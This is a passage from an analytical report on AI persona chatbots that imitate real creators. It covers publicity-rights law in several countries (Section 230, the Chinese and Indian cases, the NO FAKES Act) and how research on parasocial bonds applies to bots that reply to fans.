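The first is called Tilda Marsh AI and answers camping questions in a clone of her voice. She can rely on the statute for her name and on *Midler* for her voice, and the bot does exactly what made her popular. The company would reply that the model generates each answer anew, so her persona is only raw material, and that subscribers are paying for useful advice. It could add that the label prevents anyone from thinking she is speaking, and that the *Waits* jury had to find that kind of confusion. But *No Doubt* makes new output a weak defence, and her claim over the name doesn't depend on confusion. If subscribers only wanted the advice, the company could sell it under another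 name. Marsh would probably win in both California and New York.

Without the voice, the second bot is just text under her name. She still has a claim because the statute covers names, but the company now has a more serious free-speech argument, since writers have long invented dialogue for real people. In 2018 a California appeals court threw out a suit by the actress Olivia de Havilland over the television series *Feud*, which showed another actress playing her in an imagined interview. The court held that such works do not need their subject's permission.

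Marsh would answer that *Feud* told a story about de Havilland, while this bot offers a service as Marsh. That seems the better view for a bot that recommends tents all day. The argument shifts if a fan has made the bot for a story in which Marsh solves murders at a campsite. The Character.AI bot that casts the singer Jungkook as a chief executive is similar, and its invented plot gives it a better defence than most advice bots have. Its weakness is that the plot may be thin and the singer's fame the main attraction, which brings back *Comedy III*'s question about value. None of the older cases settles how much plot is enough. (*Angwin v. Superhuman* concerns a different text product, Grammarly's use of writers' names.)

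The third bot doesn't use Marsh's name or picture. It calls itself the Tent Woman, opens with Marsh's catchphrase, refuses sponsors and recalls the winter she spent in a leaking tent in Wales. Every regular viewer would recognise her. She has no claim under the statute or under New York's, but *White* protects identity taken by any means, and Keller won his appeal even though the player modelled on him had no name on his jersey. The company would argue that anyone may talk drily about expensive tents. It would rely on *Waits*, which left style free to copy, and on Kozinski's warning against giving people a monopoly over their line of work.

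This is the closest of the four cases. I expect the result to depend on evidence about the bot, above all whether its system prompt or advertising refers to Marsh. The personal history would also hurt the company, since there is no reason for a generic camping expert to claim to remember her winter in Wales. Without such evidence, the company should probably win. Otherwise, Marsh could sue over every bot that advises people to buy less.

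The last bot, Tilda Cash, urges everyone to buy a gold-plated tent and a butler to put it up. It exaggerates and reverses what Marsh is known for, so the reference to her is recognisable but the bot is plainly not her. In 1996 another federal appeals court protected trading cards that caricatured baseball players, although the maker sold them for profit. Marsh's best reply is that anyone can call something a joke. Samsung's advertisement was a joke too, and Goodwin rejected the company's parody argument because the joke mainly served to sell video recorders.

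Tilda Cash should still win, provided it stays funny. Unlike a printed trading card, a chatbot can drift towards the general model's usual behaviour in a long conversation and start giving sincere advice under a name that sounds like hers. This also makes it harder to win early. Bloomberg Law's *Video Games, the Right of Publicity, and Transformative Use* quotes a California ruling that a judge can often decide the question "simply by viewing the work". With a bot, the judge would have to choose which conversations to read. *Young v. NeoCortext*, about a face-swapping app, has already raised similar difficulties for AI products.

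### Whether Section 230 protects the platform

Fans make many of the unauthorised bots, and suing a fan is rarely worthwhile. The platform is a more useful defendant because it has money and can delete the bot. Section 230 generally shields platforms from liability for information that users provide, but it doesn't apply to "any law pertaining to intellectual property". Federal appeals courts disagree about whether that exception covers state publicity rights.

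In *Perfect 10 v. CCBill* (2007), a publisher of erotic photographs sued companies that provided hosting and payment services to websites that had allegedly stolen its images. The Ninth Circuit read Section 230's exception for intellectual property law as covering only federal law, such as copyright and trademark law. The court reasoned that state laws vary widely, and that exposing websites to all of them would defeat the purpose of Section 230. Under this reading, Section 230 can block a state-law publicity claim over something a user posted.

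The Third Circuit disagreed in *Hepp v. Facebook* (2021). A security camera in a shop had photographed Karen Hepp, a Philadelphia newsreader, and the picture appeared without her permission in a dating advertisement on Facebook. The court held, by two votes to one, that the plain meaning of the exception covers state as well as federal intellectual property law. It also held that Pennsylvania's right of publicity counts as intellectual property because it protects the commercial value of a person's identity, so Hepp's claim against Facebook could go ahead.

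The Third Circuit has the more natural reading of "any law", because Congress could have written "federal" and did not, though the Ninth Circuit's concern about fifty different rules is reasonable. For now, the answer depends on where a creator sues. Meta and Character.AI are based in California, where *CCBill* applies. But a plaintiff can usually also sue a company in the state where it is incorporated, and many technology companies are incorporated in Delaware, which is in the Third Circuit. In New York, a federal trial judge held in 2023 that the state's statute protects privacy and so falls outside the intellectual property exception.

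Even in California, the platform must show that someone else provided the information. The fan typically enters a persona bot's name, picture and greeting, but the platform's model writes the replies. Section 230 defines a provider as anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing the information, which seems to include a company whose model writes the sentences. The company can argue that its model is a neutral tool that carries out the fan's instructions, but that is hard to accept when the instructions are as short as most on Character.AI, where the model has to invent nearly everything the character says. During a Supreme Court hearing in 2023, Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested that AI-generated content might fall outside Section 230's protection, but no appeals court seems to have decided the point for a persona bot.

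Section 230 is least likely to protect a chatbot's replies, but a publicity claim is usually strongest over the creator's name and picture, which the fan supplied. In the Ninth Circuit, a platform might therefore escape the simplest claim and still have to defend the replies its model generated in the creator's name. It would have more trouble with bots it made or promoted itself. Meta, for example, could hardly describe its Taylor Swift "parody" bots as somebody else's information, because its own product leader had built them.

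## Court cases and statutes on AI replicas

The court decision most relevant to persona bots comes from China. A Shanghai company ran a bookkeeping app in which users could create an "AI companion" to chat with. Many based theirs on the same public figure, surnamed He, who sued in the Beijing Internet Court and won.

The Beijing Internet Court's *Top Ten Typical Cases in Five Categories* explains how the companion worked. Users gave it the plaintiff's name and photographs and chose a relationship, such as boyfriend or brother. The company's software grouped companions by identity and recommended the He companion to other users. Users could also "train" it by uploading text, pictures and animated images that suited the character. Some users helped review the uploads, which the software sorted into a collection for the companion to use in conversation. According to the court's later account,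 translated in National Law Review's *Early Jurisprudence from Beijing on the Intersection of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the companion could send "sultry phrases" and emoticons made from the plaintiff's portraits.

The company argued that users had done all of this, and that it had only supplied the technology, banned infringement in its user agreement, and deleted the companion when the plaintiff complained. The court rejected this defence because the app's core function depended on rules and algorithms the company had designed, which encouraged users to make the material. It therefore treated the company as a content provider rather than a neutral technical service. It added that a developer is more likely than an ordinary user to be able to get a person's permission for commercial use.

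The court found that the company had infringed the plaintiff's rights to their name and likeness, as well as their general personality rights, which in Chinese law protect personal dignity and freedom where no specific right fully covers the harm. The app had combined a name, a face and personality traits into a character that made users feel they were really interacting with the plaintiff.

This third finding matters most for persona bots. Users set up the companion themselves in a feature called "AI companion", so few can have thought that the plaintiff was typing. The court still counted the feeling of real interaction as part of the wrong. On that reasoning, a clear AI label would not have protected the company from liability, and a text-only bot that uses a creator's name and manner but not her picture might still infringe her rights.

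The company had to apologise and pay RMB 203,000, roughly $30,000, for economic loss, expenses and distress. It appealed but then withdrew the appeal. The Supreme People's Court chose the decision as a "typical case", which means it influences other Chinese courts but is not a binding precedent.

The companion seems to have relied mostly on lines that users supplied, so the same excuse would be even weaker for a bot whose replies come from the company's own model. A company that offered only a general model and never recommended the bot could try to argue that its case is different. But a site that ranks and promotes its characters, as Character.AI does, looks much more like the bookkeeping app.

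### Grammarly's Expert Review

In August 2025 the writing app Grammarly gave its paying customers a tool called Expert Review, which commented on their drafts under the names of well-known writers. One of those writers, the investigative journalist Julia Angwin, sued Grammarly's owner, Superhuman, in a federal court in New York on 11 March 2026. She had learned of the tool from an article that the journalist Casey Newton had published two days earlier.

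In *Angwin v. Superhuman Platform, Inc*, Julia Angwin's lawyers, Romer-Friedman and Berman (2026), describe what a customer saw. After reading a draft, the tool displayed the message "Applying ideas from Julia Angwin" and a short biography of her. Comments such as "Lead with personal stake" and "Sharpen the opening" then appeared under her name beside passages in the draft. Clicking a comment produced a longer suggestion that Grammarly described as "inspired" by her, and a button inserted sample text into the draft. Other customers got comments under the names of Stephen King or the astrophysicist Neil deGrasse Tyson. Subscriptions cost $12 a month.

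Although Expert Review never spoke as Angwin, her case matters for text bots because it doesn't depend on a cloned voice or face. She claims that Superhuman used her name to sell a product without asking her. The word "inspired" could affect whether readers thought she had written the comments, but it doesn't address that claim, because her name would still be part of what they paid for.

The complaint also raises the problem of fidelity. It alleges that Grammarly analysed Angwin's published work to infer what advice she would give, and that she may disagree with the results. A student who got a bad grade after following the advice might blame her. Angwin has separately called the advice bad. The comments quoted in the complaint are mostly so general that almost any editor could have written them. This makes it hard to show that they misrepresent her views, and suggests that her name added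 more to the product than her ideas did.

The plaintiff doesn't have to prove that the advice was bad. Her suit makes four claims: one under California common law, one under each of the California and New York publicity statutes, and one for unjust enrichment, the claim that Superhuman should not keep money it earned unfairly. She wants to represent everyone in the United States whose name appeared in the tool without their consent, at least hundreds of people according to the complaint.

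Angwin may find the two California claims harder to bring than the New York one. She lives in New York, where courts recognise only the statutory right, so Superhuman can argue that California's broader law doesn't apply to her. Her lawyers respond that the company built and ran the tool from its San Francisco headquarters. The New York claim looks strong on its own, since using a name inside a paid feature is hard to describe as anything but a use for trade.

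Superhuman first let writers opt out of Expert Review, then disabled it and said it would rework the tool. Its chief executive called the claims "without merit", according to AllMind AI's *Grammarly Is Facing a Class Action Lawsuit*, an automated summary of news coverage. The opt-out was a poor substitute for asking permission, because writers had to discover the tool before they could opt out. Disabling the tool ended the use of their names but doesn't cancel a claim for the previous seven months.

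The company's most promising argument is probably free speech. Anyone may write that a piece of advice draws on Angwin's books, and a tool that quoted a passage and cited its source would be legally safe. Expert Review instead attached her name to new comments on a stranger's draft. Law360's *Angwin v. Superhuman Platform, Inc* (2026) lists the case before Judge John G. Koeltl, who does not seem to have ruled on any of these questions yet.

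### Cloned voices and swapped faces

The most useful American ruling on cloned voices concerns two voice actors, Paul Lehrman and Linnea Sage. In 2019 and 2020, they accepted jobs on the freelance site Fiverr from clients who turned out to be employees of Lovo, a company that sells AI voice-overs. According to the actors, the clients had agreed in writing to limit how they used the recordings. Lovo then allegedly cloned both voices and sold the clones under invented names.

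Lovo asked the court to dismiss every claim. At that stage a judge assumes the alleged facts are true and decides whether they would support a legal claim. In *Lehrman v. Lovo, Inc*, Oetken (2025) let the main state-law claims continue, including those for breach of contract and violating New York's publicity statute. He dismissed the federal trademark claims and most of the copyright claims (Loeb & Loeb, *Lehrman v. Lovo Inc*, 2025).

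The publicity ruling supports reading "voice" in New York's statute to include a synthetic copy. Lovo argued that its software made new sounds and that it never used the actors' names, but neither argument defeated the claim. This helps a creator whose voice appears in an anonymous bot, provided she can show that the voice is hers.

The contract claim was based on a series of online messages. Skadden's *New York Court Tackles the Legality of AI Voice Cloning* (2025) notes that the judge accepted these as enough to plead an enforceable contract. A creator who writes "for this video only" to a client may therefore have a claim if the client clones her voice, even without a formal licence.

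Copyright was less useful because it protects a recording but not the voice itself. The trademark claims failed, although Tom Waits had won on a similar federal claim. He probably succeeded because many people recognised his voice, whereas few listeners could name the actor behind an ordinary voice-over. A popular podcaster's case would be closer to Waits's.

The Beijing Internet Court reached a similar result in a case brought by a voice actor surnamed Yin. He had recorded audio for a media company, which owned the copyright in the recording. The media company passed the recording to a software company, which used it to make a text-to-speech product. According to National Law Review, the court held that owning the recording did not include a right to let others clone the voice. The product used only Yin's voice and matched its tone, intonation and pronunciation closely enough for people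 to connect it with him.

Suppose Tilda Marsh records an audiobook and her publisher owns the recording. Under the reasoning in Yin's case, the publisher could sell the audiobook but not license her voice for a chatbot. A vendor that relied on the publisher's assurance would also risk having to pay. In Yin's case, the software company had a signed data agreement with the media company, and the court still ordered both to pay.

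Another Beijing case involved someone much closer to an influencer, an education and childcare expert surnamed Li. A video promoting a bookseller's books combined footage of Li's lectures with an AI copy of Li's voice. The court held the bookseller jointly liable with the livestreamer who had posted the video, because the bookseller profited from it and could have checked whether Li had agreed. A retailer might have the same duty to check for consent when a persona bot recommends its products.

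In *Young v. NeoCortext*, Kyland Young, a former reality television contestant, sued the maker of Reface, an app that lets users put their own faces onto images of celebrities. Knowing Machines' *Young v. NeoCortext* reports that a federal judge in California refused to dismiss the case in September 2023. He held that federal copyright law did not displace Young's publicity claim. He also declined to find at that stage that the app had transformed Young's image enough for the free-speech defence, because the rest of him was still recognisable after the face swap.

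The Beijing court analysed face-swapping differently. A company had turned a video blogger's clips into templates, keeping the clothes, make-up and movements but replacing the face. The court held that this did not infringe the blogger's likeness, because viewers would recognise somebody else. But it found that the company had violated the blogger's rights over personal information, because its software had to process the original face to replace it. By the same reasoning, a company in China that built a persona bot from a creator's videos and gave it another name might be liable for how it used the videos, even if no fan could recognise the creator.

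The two American rulings show that existing law can apply to AI replicas, and that a company may not be able to end such a case before the plaintiff can gather evidence. Neither ruling decided who should win.

### Interim orders in India

India has no statute devoted to personality rights, so its judges protect those rights through a combination of privacy, trademark and copyright law. In May 2024 the Delhi High Court issued an interim order that is one of the few in any country to deal so directly with a chatbot of a living performer. It granted the film actor Jackie Shroff protection against several businesses that used his name, image or voice, including one that offered an unlicensed AI chatbot based on his persona.

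The order is a limited guide to the law. An interim order protects the plaintiff while the case continues, and a judge may grant one before hearing the other side's full argument. The chatbot was also one item in a long list that included merchandise, so the court had little reason to examine the chatbot's responses or how users understood them.

The judge granted some of Shroff's requests but refused to order the immediate removal of a YouTube video that presented clips of the actor as witty comebacks, because of the risk to creative expression. The ruling suggests that an Indian court might treat a bot that makes fun of an actor differently from one that sells his companionship.

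Other performers have since obtained similar orders. In July 2024 the Bombay High Court restrained companies whose AI tools let users imitate the singer Arijit Singh, and in September 2025 the Delhi High Court protected the actor Aishwarya Rai Bachchan against misuse of her identity, including with AI. These orders help creators mainly because they are fast, but a broad order can also affect fans and parodists who never had a chance to contest it.

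### The NO FAKES Act and text-only bots

The U.S. Congress is considering the *NO FAKES Act of 2026* (S. 4591), a Senate bill that would give every individual, famous or not, a national right to authorise digital replicas of their voice or visual likeness. Its sponsors introduced it in May 2026, and the Senate Judiciary Committee replaced the text in June. The details below come from the revised version.

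The bill defines a digital replica as a new, computer-generated and "highly realistic" representation that is "readily identifiable as the voice or visual likeness of an individual". It must be part of a recording, image, audiovisual work or transmission in which the person did not appear. A real performance also counts if someone has materially altered its fundamental character.

A text-only persona bot almost certainly falls outside this definition. The bill does not protect names or opinions, and imitating someone's writing style does not produce a voice or a visual likeness. Nobody would ordinarily call a paragraph a highly realistic representation of how someone sounds, though a lawyer could argue that a writer's style is her "voice" and that sending text is a "transmission". The bill, which the Authors Guild supports, would not have helped Angwin.

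If the bot also uses a picture, the bill may cover the picture but not the chat. An ordinary photograph of Marsh on the bot's profile is not computer-generated, so the definition doesn't cover it. A realistic AI portrait of her is covered, but the company could remove it and leave the bot chatting under her name. A cartoon of her would probably not be realistic enough to be covered. The bill does address images like the lingerie pictures that Meta's celebrity bots generated.

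A bot that speaks in Marsh's cloned voice is much easier to bring within the bill. The basic prohibition covers making a replica available to the public, and a company might argue that its bot's replies are private because each goes to a single fan. But the bill also prohibits offering the public a product primarily designed to produce unauthorised replicas of a specifically identified person. A paid service called Tilda Marsh AI that talks in her voice fits that description well. A general speech tool does not, unless its maker promotes it for copying particular people without permission.

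### Licences, takedowns and penalties

An authorised bot that uses a creator's voice or face would need a written licence that describes the intended uses in reasonably specific terms. For a living adult, the licence could last no more than ten years. The original text let an authorised representative sign for the creator, but the committee's version requires a living adult to sign personally, so a manager could not agree to a bot without the creator's knowledge.

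Under the bill, licences for minors could last no more than five years, would end when the minor turns 18, and would need a court's approval. These conditions would not apply to licences governed by a union agreement on digital replicas. The bill would also impose no liability for conduct under a licence signed before the bill becomes law.

Creators could license the right but not transfer it outright while alive, and the committee added that they could not lose it through bankruptcy. After a creator's death, the right would pass to their heirs for ten years. The heirs could renew it every five years, up to 70 years after the death, if they showed recent public use. Keeping a recording of the person on sale would count as public use, so a popular musician's estate could renew the right easily.

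Under one clause, a replica in a recording that the creator authorised may stay in use after the licence ends, within the licence's terms. That makes sense for a finished film. For a voice bot, the clause would probably protect old audio clips but not new replies, since the company would be making those after its permission had run out.

The takedown system works in steps:

1. The creator sends the online service a notice that identifies her, says where the material is, and states in good faith that the use is unauthorised and no exception applies.
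2. The service removes the material as soon as that is technologically and practically feasible. A site built mainly on user uploads must also remove later copies that match the file's digital fingerprint, a code that identifies that exact material.
3. The person who posted it can object in a counter-notice, with a signature that a notary has witnessed.
4. The service may restore the material after at least 14 days, unless the creator sues.

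This works much better for a fake song than for a chatbot. A song has the same fingerprint wherever someone uploads it, but a bot produces new audio every time, so removing one reply would not stop the next. Marsh would have to identify the bot itself in her notice, and the site's duty to catch later copies might not help if a fan rebuilt the bot with a slightly different greeting. The bill expressly imposes no broader duty to monitor.

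A successful creator could recover her actual losses plus the defendant's profits, or these fixed amounts if they came to more:

| Who broke the rule | For replicas | For a product made to produce them |
|---|---|---|
| An individual | $5,000 per work | $5,000 per product |
| A company that is not an online service | $25,000 per work | $25,000 per product |
| An online service that tried in good faith to comply | $25,000 per work | $25,000 per product |
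| An online service that did not | $5,000 per copy or showing, up to $750,000 per work | $750,000 per product |

The word "work" is hard to apply to a talking bot. Suppose an ordinary company's unauthorised bot gives 1,000 spoken replies in Marsh's voice. The fixed amount is $25,000 if a court treats the bot as one product, and $25 million if it treats each reply as a separate work that the company made available to the public. The smaller figure seems closer to what the drafters intended for a product, but the text is ambiguous.

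Liability also depends on what the defendant knew. An online service that hosts other people's material is normally liable only if it has received a valid notice or court order, or deliberately avoided receiving one. Other defendants are liable only if they actually know that the replica is unauthorised or wilfully avoid finding out. A company that cloned Marsh's voice without speaking to her would struggle to claim ignorance. The bill would also count as an intellectual property law under Section 230, which would remove the disagreement between courts for the replicas it covers.

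The exceptions cover news, documentaries, biographical works, commentary, criticism, scholarship, satire, parody, and brief or negligible uses. None of them applies to sexually explicit material.

A company could not escape liability by announcing that a bot was unauthorised or AI-generated, which makes sense for a rule about consent. A clear notice might still help a documentary maker qualify for the biographical exception, which is unavailable when a replica creates the false impression that the person really took part. A bot that sells camping advice would not qualify even with a notice, because it is not a documentary.

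### The argument over free speech

The committee approved the bill unanimously by voice vote on 18 June 2026, according to Holland & Knight (2026). At the same meeting, however, the Republican senators Mike Lee, Ted Cruz and Eric Schmitt raised free-speech concerns, and the Democrat Alex Padilla pointed to the burden on platforms, according to Cogent Strategies' *Your Face, Your Voice, Your Right*.

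Cruz blocked the bill on the Senate floor on 30 September, according to Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026). The bill met another objection there on 17 November. No later vote seems to have taken place, so none of these rules is in force as of early December 2026.

The bill's supporters argue that the technology has made an old wrong common and easy to commit. *Blackburn, Coons, Salazar, Dean, Colleagues Introduce Revised Version of NO FAKES Act* (2026), published by Senator Marsha Blackburn's office, includes the sponsors' examples of a viral song with fake vocals by Drake and The Weeknd and a fake recording of a Baltimore headteacher making racist remarks. The headteacher's case supports the sponsors' decision to protect everyone, because a convincing recording could cost him his job even though he had no fame to profit from. Performers'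 unions and record companies back the bill, as do OpenAI, YouTube and Disney.

The bill's broad support is only limited reassurance, because the bill serves its supporters' interests, though they may also sincerely want to protect people. It largely protects companies that offer general AI tools, unless a tool is designed or marketed for unauthorised replicas, and it gives platforms a procedure that limits their liability. Record companies that hold exclusive contracts with musicians could sue themselves. Individual users are the most likely to lose from excessive removals, and they have less influence over the bill's wording.

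The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group and one of the bill's main critics, objected that an earlier version pushed platforms towards automatic filters and made it too easy to unmask anonymous speakers. The revised bill addresses some of these objections with its counter-notice and with penalties of at least $25,000 for knowingly false notices, including those sent without a good-faith review. But a court clerk could still issue a subpoena for a user's identity based on paperwork alone, without a judge first deciding whether the complaint had merit.

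Platforms also still have more reason to remove a parody than to keep it up, because they lose almost nothing by removing it and may have to defend a lawsuit if they don't. To contest the removal, the parodist has to find a notary, give an address and agree to be sued in a federal court. Many would give up, even if their parody was plainly lawful.

The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE), a free-speech organisation, makes the more basic objection that realistic portrayals of real people are often protected speech, and that laws against fraud and defamation already deal with many harmful ones. In its view, the bill prohibits too much and then relies on a list of exceptions to allow some of it again.

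The objection is strong for fiction. Suppose the story in which Marsh solves murders at a campsite were an audio drama in her cloned voice. It wouldn't be news, it might not be parody, and its wholly invented plot would be hard to call biographical. Its author might win under the First Amendment, but would have to pay a lawyer to defend the case. An exception for works that plainly present themselves as fiction would solve much of this problem.

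This argument is less persuasive for a service that sells advice in a creator's cloned voice. The bot doesn't comment on her, and anyone can offer the same advice in another voice. Fraud and defamation law would also fail to cover many of these bots, since a labelled one may deceive nobody and say nothing insulting. The case for requiring consent therefore seems strongest for these voice bots, even if the bill is too broad elsewhere.

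### Tennessee, Denmark and the United Kingdom

Tennessee's ELVIS Act, in force since July 2024, resembles parts of the federal bill. It defines a person's voice to include a simulation, so a company can't argue that nobody used the real voice. It also covers people who knowingly publish an unauthorised voice or likeness, or who supply a tool whose primary purpose is to produce one. Tennessee separately protects names against unauthorised use in advertising and sales, so a paid text bot under a musician's name might be unlawful there even though the NO FAKES Act would not cover it.

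The federal bill would leave the ELVIS Act in place. It would override state laws on replicas in expressive works, except those that existed on 2 January 2025, so states without such laws by then would have less room to write new ones. Claims over the use of a name alone would be unaffected, which would help writers.

In 2025, Denmark's government proposed using the country's copyright act to protect everyone against realistic digital imitations of their appearance or voice until 50 years after their death. Anyone who wanted to share such an imitation publicly would need the person's consent, with exceptions for satire, parody and social criticism. Like the American bill, the proposal focuses on what people can see and hear. It would likely cover a bot that cloned a creator's voice, but a text bot that misstated a creator's opinions would be illegal only if it broke another law.

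The United Kingdom has no general right of publicity, but a celebrity can sue for passing off, which means misleading the public about where a product comes from or who has approved it. The singer Rihanna won such a case over a T-shirt with her photograph on it, but only because buyers were likely to think she had endorsed it. Performers also have rights over recordings of their performances, but those rights do not clearly cover an imitation that software generates from scratch.

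A label could therefore matter far more in the UK than under the NO FAKES Act. A company that sold "an unofficial AI, not approved by Tilda Marsh" would have a serious defence to a passing-off claim. But passing off can protect a name even when no voice or picture is used, so a company selling a text bot that falsely claimed Marsh's approval would risk liability. The law protects fans quite well from being misled about endorsement, but it poorly protects a creator who simply doesn't want to be copied.

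In December 2024, the UK government raised the possibility of stronger protection against digital replicas in its consultation on copyright and AI. Equity, the performers' union, has campaigned since 2022 for better rights over members' voices and likenesses, and was still campaigning in November 2026. Like the American and Danish proposals, a British law limited to voices and likenesses would not cover most of the fan-made bots on Character.AI, because they imitate real people mainly in writing.

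## What parasocial research predicts

Most of these laws protect the person a bot imitates. A bot's effect on a fan depends partly on the fan's existing bond with the creator. Social scientists have studied such bonds since the 1950s, but almost all of their evidence concerns human performers and fictional characters, so it can only suggest how persona bots will affect fans.

### Horton and Wohl's account

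In 1956 Donald Horton and R. Richard Wohl published *Mass Communication and Para-Social Interaction* in the journal *Psychiatry*. They noticed that radio, television and film let audiences meet remote and famous people as if they were friends. They called this "seeming face-to-face relationship" between spectator and performer para-social, in a passage quoted in Reagle's *Parasocial relationships, ‘stans’, and ‘try guys’*.

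The performer creates the illusion of conversation by talking directly to the audience and behaving as though it had replied. Viewers do respond, if only in their heads, but the performer can't hear them and has to guess their response. The more the performer seems to adjust to the expected response, the more the audience tends to give it. Horton and Wohl called this para-social interaction.

An extreme case on American radio of the time was Lonesome Gal, a husky-voiced presenter known only by that name. TIME's *Radio* reports that she called her listener "muffin" and "baby" and said she loved him better than anybody in the world. Truck drivers, soldiers and teenagers across the country heard the same endearments.

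Hippel (2003), in *Parasoziale Interaktion*, a close reading of Horton and Wohl's 1956 paper, explains how they distinguished parasocial interaction from ordinary interaction. The decisive difference is that parasocial interaction isn't really mutual. Viewers can choose among the relationships on offer, but they can't start a new kind or change an existing one. Viewers can also leave at any moment and have little responsibility for keeping the relationship going, but Horton and Wohl saw that as a difference of degree.

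Hippel also corrects a common misreading by pointing out that Horton and Wohl thought these bonds were normal and usually supplemented people's other relationships. They considered it extreme for a bond to replace those relationships. One advantage of these bonds is that viewers can try out a role without having to present themselves to anybody.

### Interaction, relationship and worship

Later researchers distinguished parasocial interaction from parasocial relationships. Parasocial interaction happens during exposure, when a viewer feels that the performer is aware of them, paying attention to them and responding to them. A parasocial relationship lasts between exposures. For example, a man who has watched Tilda Marsh's camping reviews for years may wonder between videos whether her knee is better. Celebrity worship is a much stronger absorption in a famous person and can resemble an addiction.

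*The Oxford Handbook of Parasocial Experiences* (Forster, 2023) reviews 21 scales for measuring parasocial experiences. The table shows two of them, along with the usual scale for celebrity worship.

| | Scale | What one item asks |
|---|---|---|
| Parasocial interaction | Experience of Parasocial Interaction Scale, 6 items | Whether the performer seemed to react to what the viewer said or did |
| Parasocial relationship | Parasocial Interaction Scale, 20 items or 10 | Whether a favourite newscaster is "like an old friend" |
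| Celebrity worship | Celebrity Attitude Scale | Whether the fan would probably do something illegal if the celebrity asked |

The 20-item scale's name is misleading because most of its items concern the lasting relationship, such as missing a newscaster who is on holiday, rather than interaction. When Dibble and colleagues tested it in 2016, its scores correlated at 0.71 to 0.75 with measures of parasocial friendship, but at only 0.44 with the six-item scale for interaction. Of 105 studies that used the scale, only 36% used either version in full, so two studies of "parasocial interaction" may have measured rather different things.

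The Celebrity Attitude Scale, which McCutcheon, Lange and Houran proposed in 2002, also has milder items, such as enjoying talking about the celebrity with friends. Stever, in *Additional Resources*, accepts that the scale can identify people who are overly absorbed in a celebrity, but criticises the idea of celebrity worship behind it. A fan can think of Marsh as an old friend without being willing to break the law for her. Most fans with a parasocial relationship are nowhere near that extreme, which is important when considering persona bots.

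### Causes and effects of the bonds

*Antecedents and Effects of Parasocial Relationships* (Tukachinsky, Walter and Saucier, 2020) combined 120 studies from four decades and found no significant link between social deficiencies and parasocial relationships. This does not support the popular explanation that lonely people form these bonds because they lack real ones. It fits Horton and Wohl's view that the bonds mostly add to a person's social life. The finding does not rule out that a few people replace friends with parasocial relationships, because the overall correlation could still be close to zero.

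The same analysis found only a moderate correlation between parasocial interaction and parasocial relationships, which supports treating them as separate. Their effects on persuasion did not differ, but parasocial relationships better predicted how involved people became in what they watched (Tukachinsky and colleagues).

The best summary of the research on influencers is *Parasocial Engagement With Social Media Influencers and Mental Health Outcomes* (Li, Liu and Liu, 2026), which combines 52 results from 17 studies. People with stronger parasocial ties scored higher on good outcomes such as well-being (a correlation of 0.38), but also on bad ones such as addictive use of social media and distress (0.24). Squaring these correlations gives the share of the variation that parasocial ties account for, about 14% for the good outcomes and 6% for the bad.

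These results can't show that the bonds caused either kind of outcome. Fourteen of the 17 studies surveyed people at a single point in time. Happier people may simply form warmer bonds, and someone who watches a YouTuber for four hours a day is likely to score high on both attachment and "YouTube addiction". The results are also weak evidence that making a media figure more interactive would matter a great deal. The associations appeared much stronger for parasocial interaction (0.56) than for relationships (0.22), but both numbers mix good outcomes with bad ones, and some of the "interaction" studies seem to have measured relationships. One adapted its questions from a scale on which only one item in 20 concerns interaction, according to Forster's handbook.

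Studies that follow people over time are rarer. PsyPost's *Longitudinal study shows how parasocial relationships changed over time* (2021) describes a study that surveyed 166 people four times between April and June 2020, when the pandemic kept many of them away from their friends. They grew closer to their favourite media figures. This suggests that the bonds can meet some of the need for company when people see less of their friends, though participants were also watching more, and the study had no comparison group living normally. In *How Parasocial Relationships Affect Our Self-Concepts*, Gabriel, Young and colleagues (2023) discuss how people also turn to these bonds to manage unpleasant feelings.

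Losing a media figure can be distressing. Eyal and Cohen surveyed students after the last episode of the sitcom *Friends* in 2004. *When Good Friends Say Goodbye* (2006) reports that the strength of a viewer's bond with their favourite character best predicted distress, and that lonelier viewers were also more upset. In an earlier study by Cohen, viewers who imagined losing a favourite character expected to feel somewhat as people do after a real break-up, and those with an anxious attachment style expected to feel worst. The earlier study is weaker evidence because its viewers only imagined the loss, and the *Friends* viewers could still watch repeats.

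### When the figure answers

A persona bot removes the limitation that Horton and Wohl considered decisive. Schramm writes in *Parasocial Interactions and Relationships* that communication with a media figure is one-sided because the user's reactions can't reach the figure. A bot does receive the user's reactions and can respond to them. Fans who fill in the six-item scale usually agree least with the statement that the performer reacted to what they said or did, but for someone chatting to a bot, that statement would be true of the software.

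Even slight signs of a response from a human performer can make people feel closer to the performer. In an experiment by Wulf and colleagues that Tilo Hartmann describes in Forster's handbook, viewers felt most involved with a streamer on the video site Twitch when he posted a thank-you message that included their username, less when the message thanked everyone, and least when there was no message. Dai and Walther found that people feel closer to an online performer merely from watching the performer interact with others. A chatbot impersonating a creator responds to each fan personally in every reply.

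A bot that remembers also builds a shared history with each fan. Marsh's viewers know a lot about her, but she knows nothing about them individually. Her bot can ask a fan whether the repaired tent survived the weekend. But the fan has to talk about himself to get that kind of question, so he gives up the freedom from self-presentation that Hippel counts as an advantage. *How AI Companionship Develops* (Hwang, Li and colleagues, 2025) draws on an older theory of human relationships in which people grow closer by disclosing more and more to each other, which television viewers can't do with the people they watch.

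Constant availability also matters because it removes the breaks that television bonds had when the programme ended or the newscaster went on holiday. Fans can still leave a chatbot whenever they like, but leaving may be harder when it can draw on their last conversation and has prompted them to report how tomorrow's exam goes.

### Whether "parasocial" still fits

Researchers disagree about whether to call people's relationships with chatbots parasocial. Hwang and colleagues apply the term to AI companions, while acknowledging that AI agents, unlike television personalities, can "talk back". Researchers on this side stress how the exchange feels. In their view, people can feel a personal connection to something that doesn't have the inner life they imagine, which is close enough to what Horton and Wohl described to use the term.

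Hartmann disagrees, arguing that the objective lack of reciprocity defines parasocial interaction, whereas a chatbot does respond to its user. Mistaking software for a social being, which researchers in human–computer interaction already study under other names, is a different error from mistaking a broadcast for a conversation. He thinks that without the restriction to non-reciprocal interaction, the term would cover too much to explain anything.

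The recent literature gives him some support. Abolhasani, Firoozfar and colleagues (2026), in *From Parasocial Scripts to Dyadic Persistence in Autonomous AI-Agent Communities*, look for parasocial cues in 50,338 comments that AI agents wrote to one another on a forum called Moltbook. Although the paper says it studies language and not feelings, it applies "parasocial", a term coined for audiences who can't reply, to agents that reply to each other with no human audience.

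A persona bot is a special case because it involves a third party, the creator. The fan exchanges messages with the bot but also has a tie to the creator, who usually doesn't know the fan exists. The creator may have approved the bot, set its limits and read a sample of its chats, but she takes no part in any of them.

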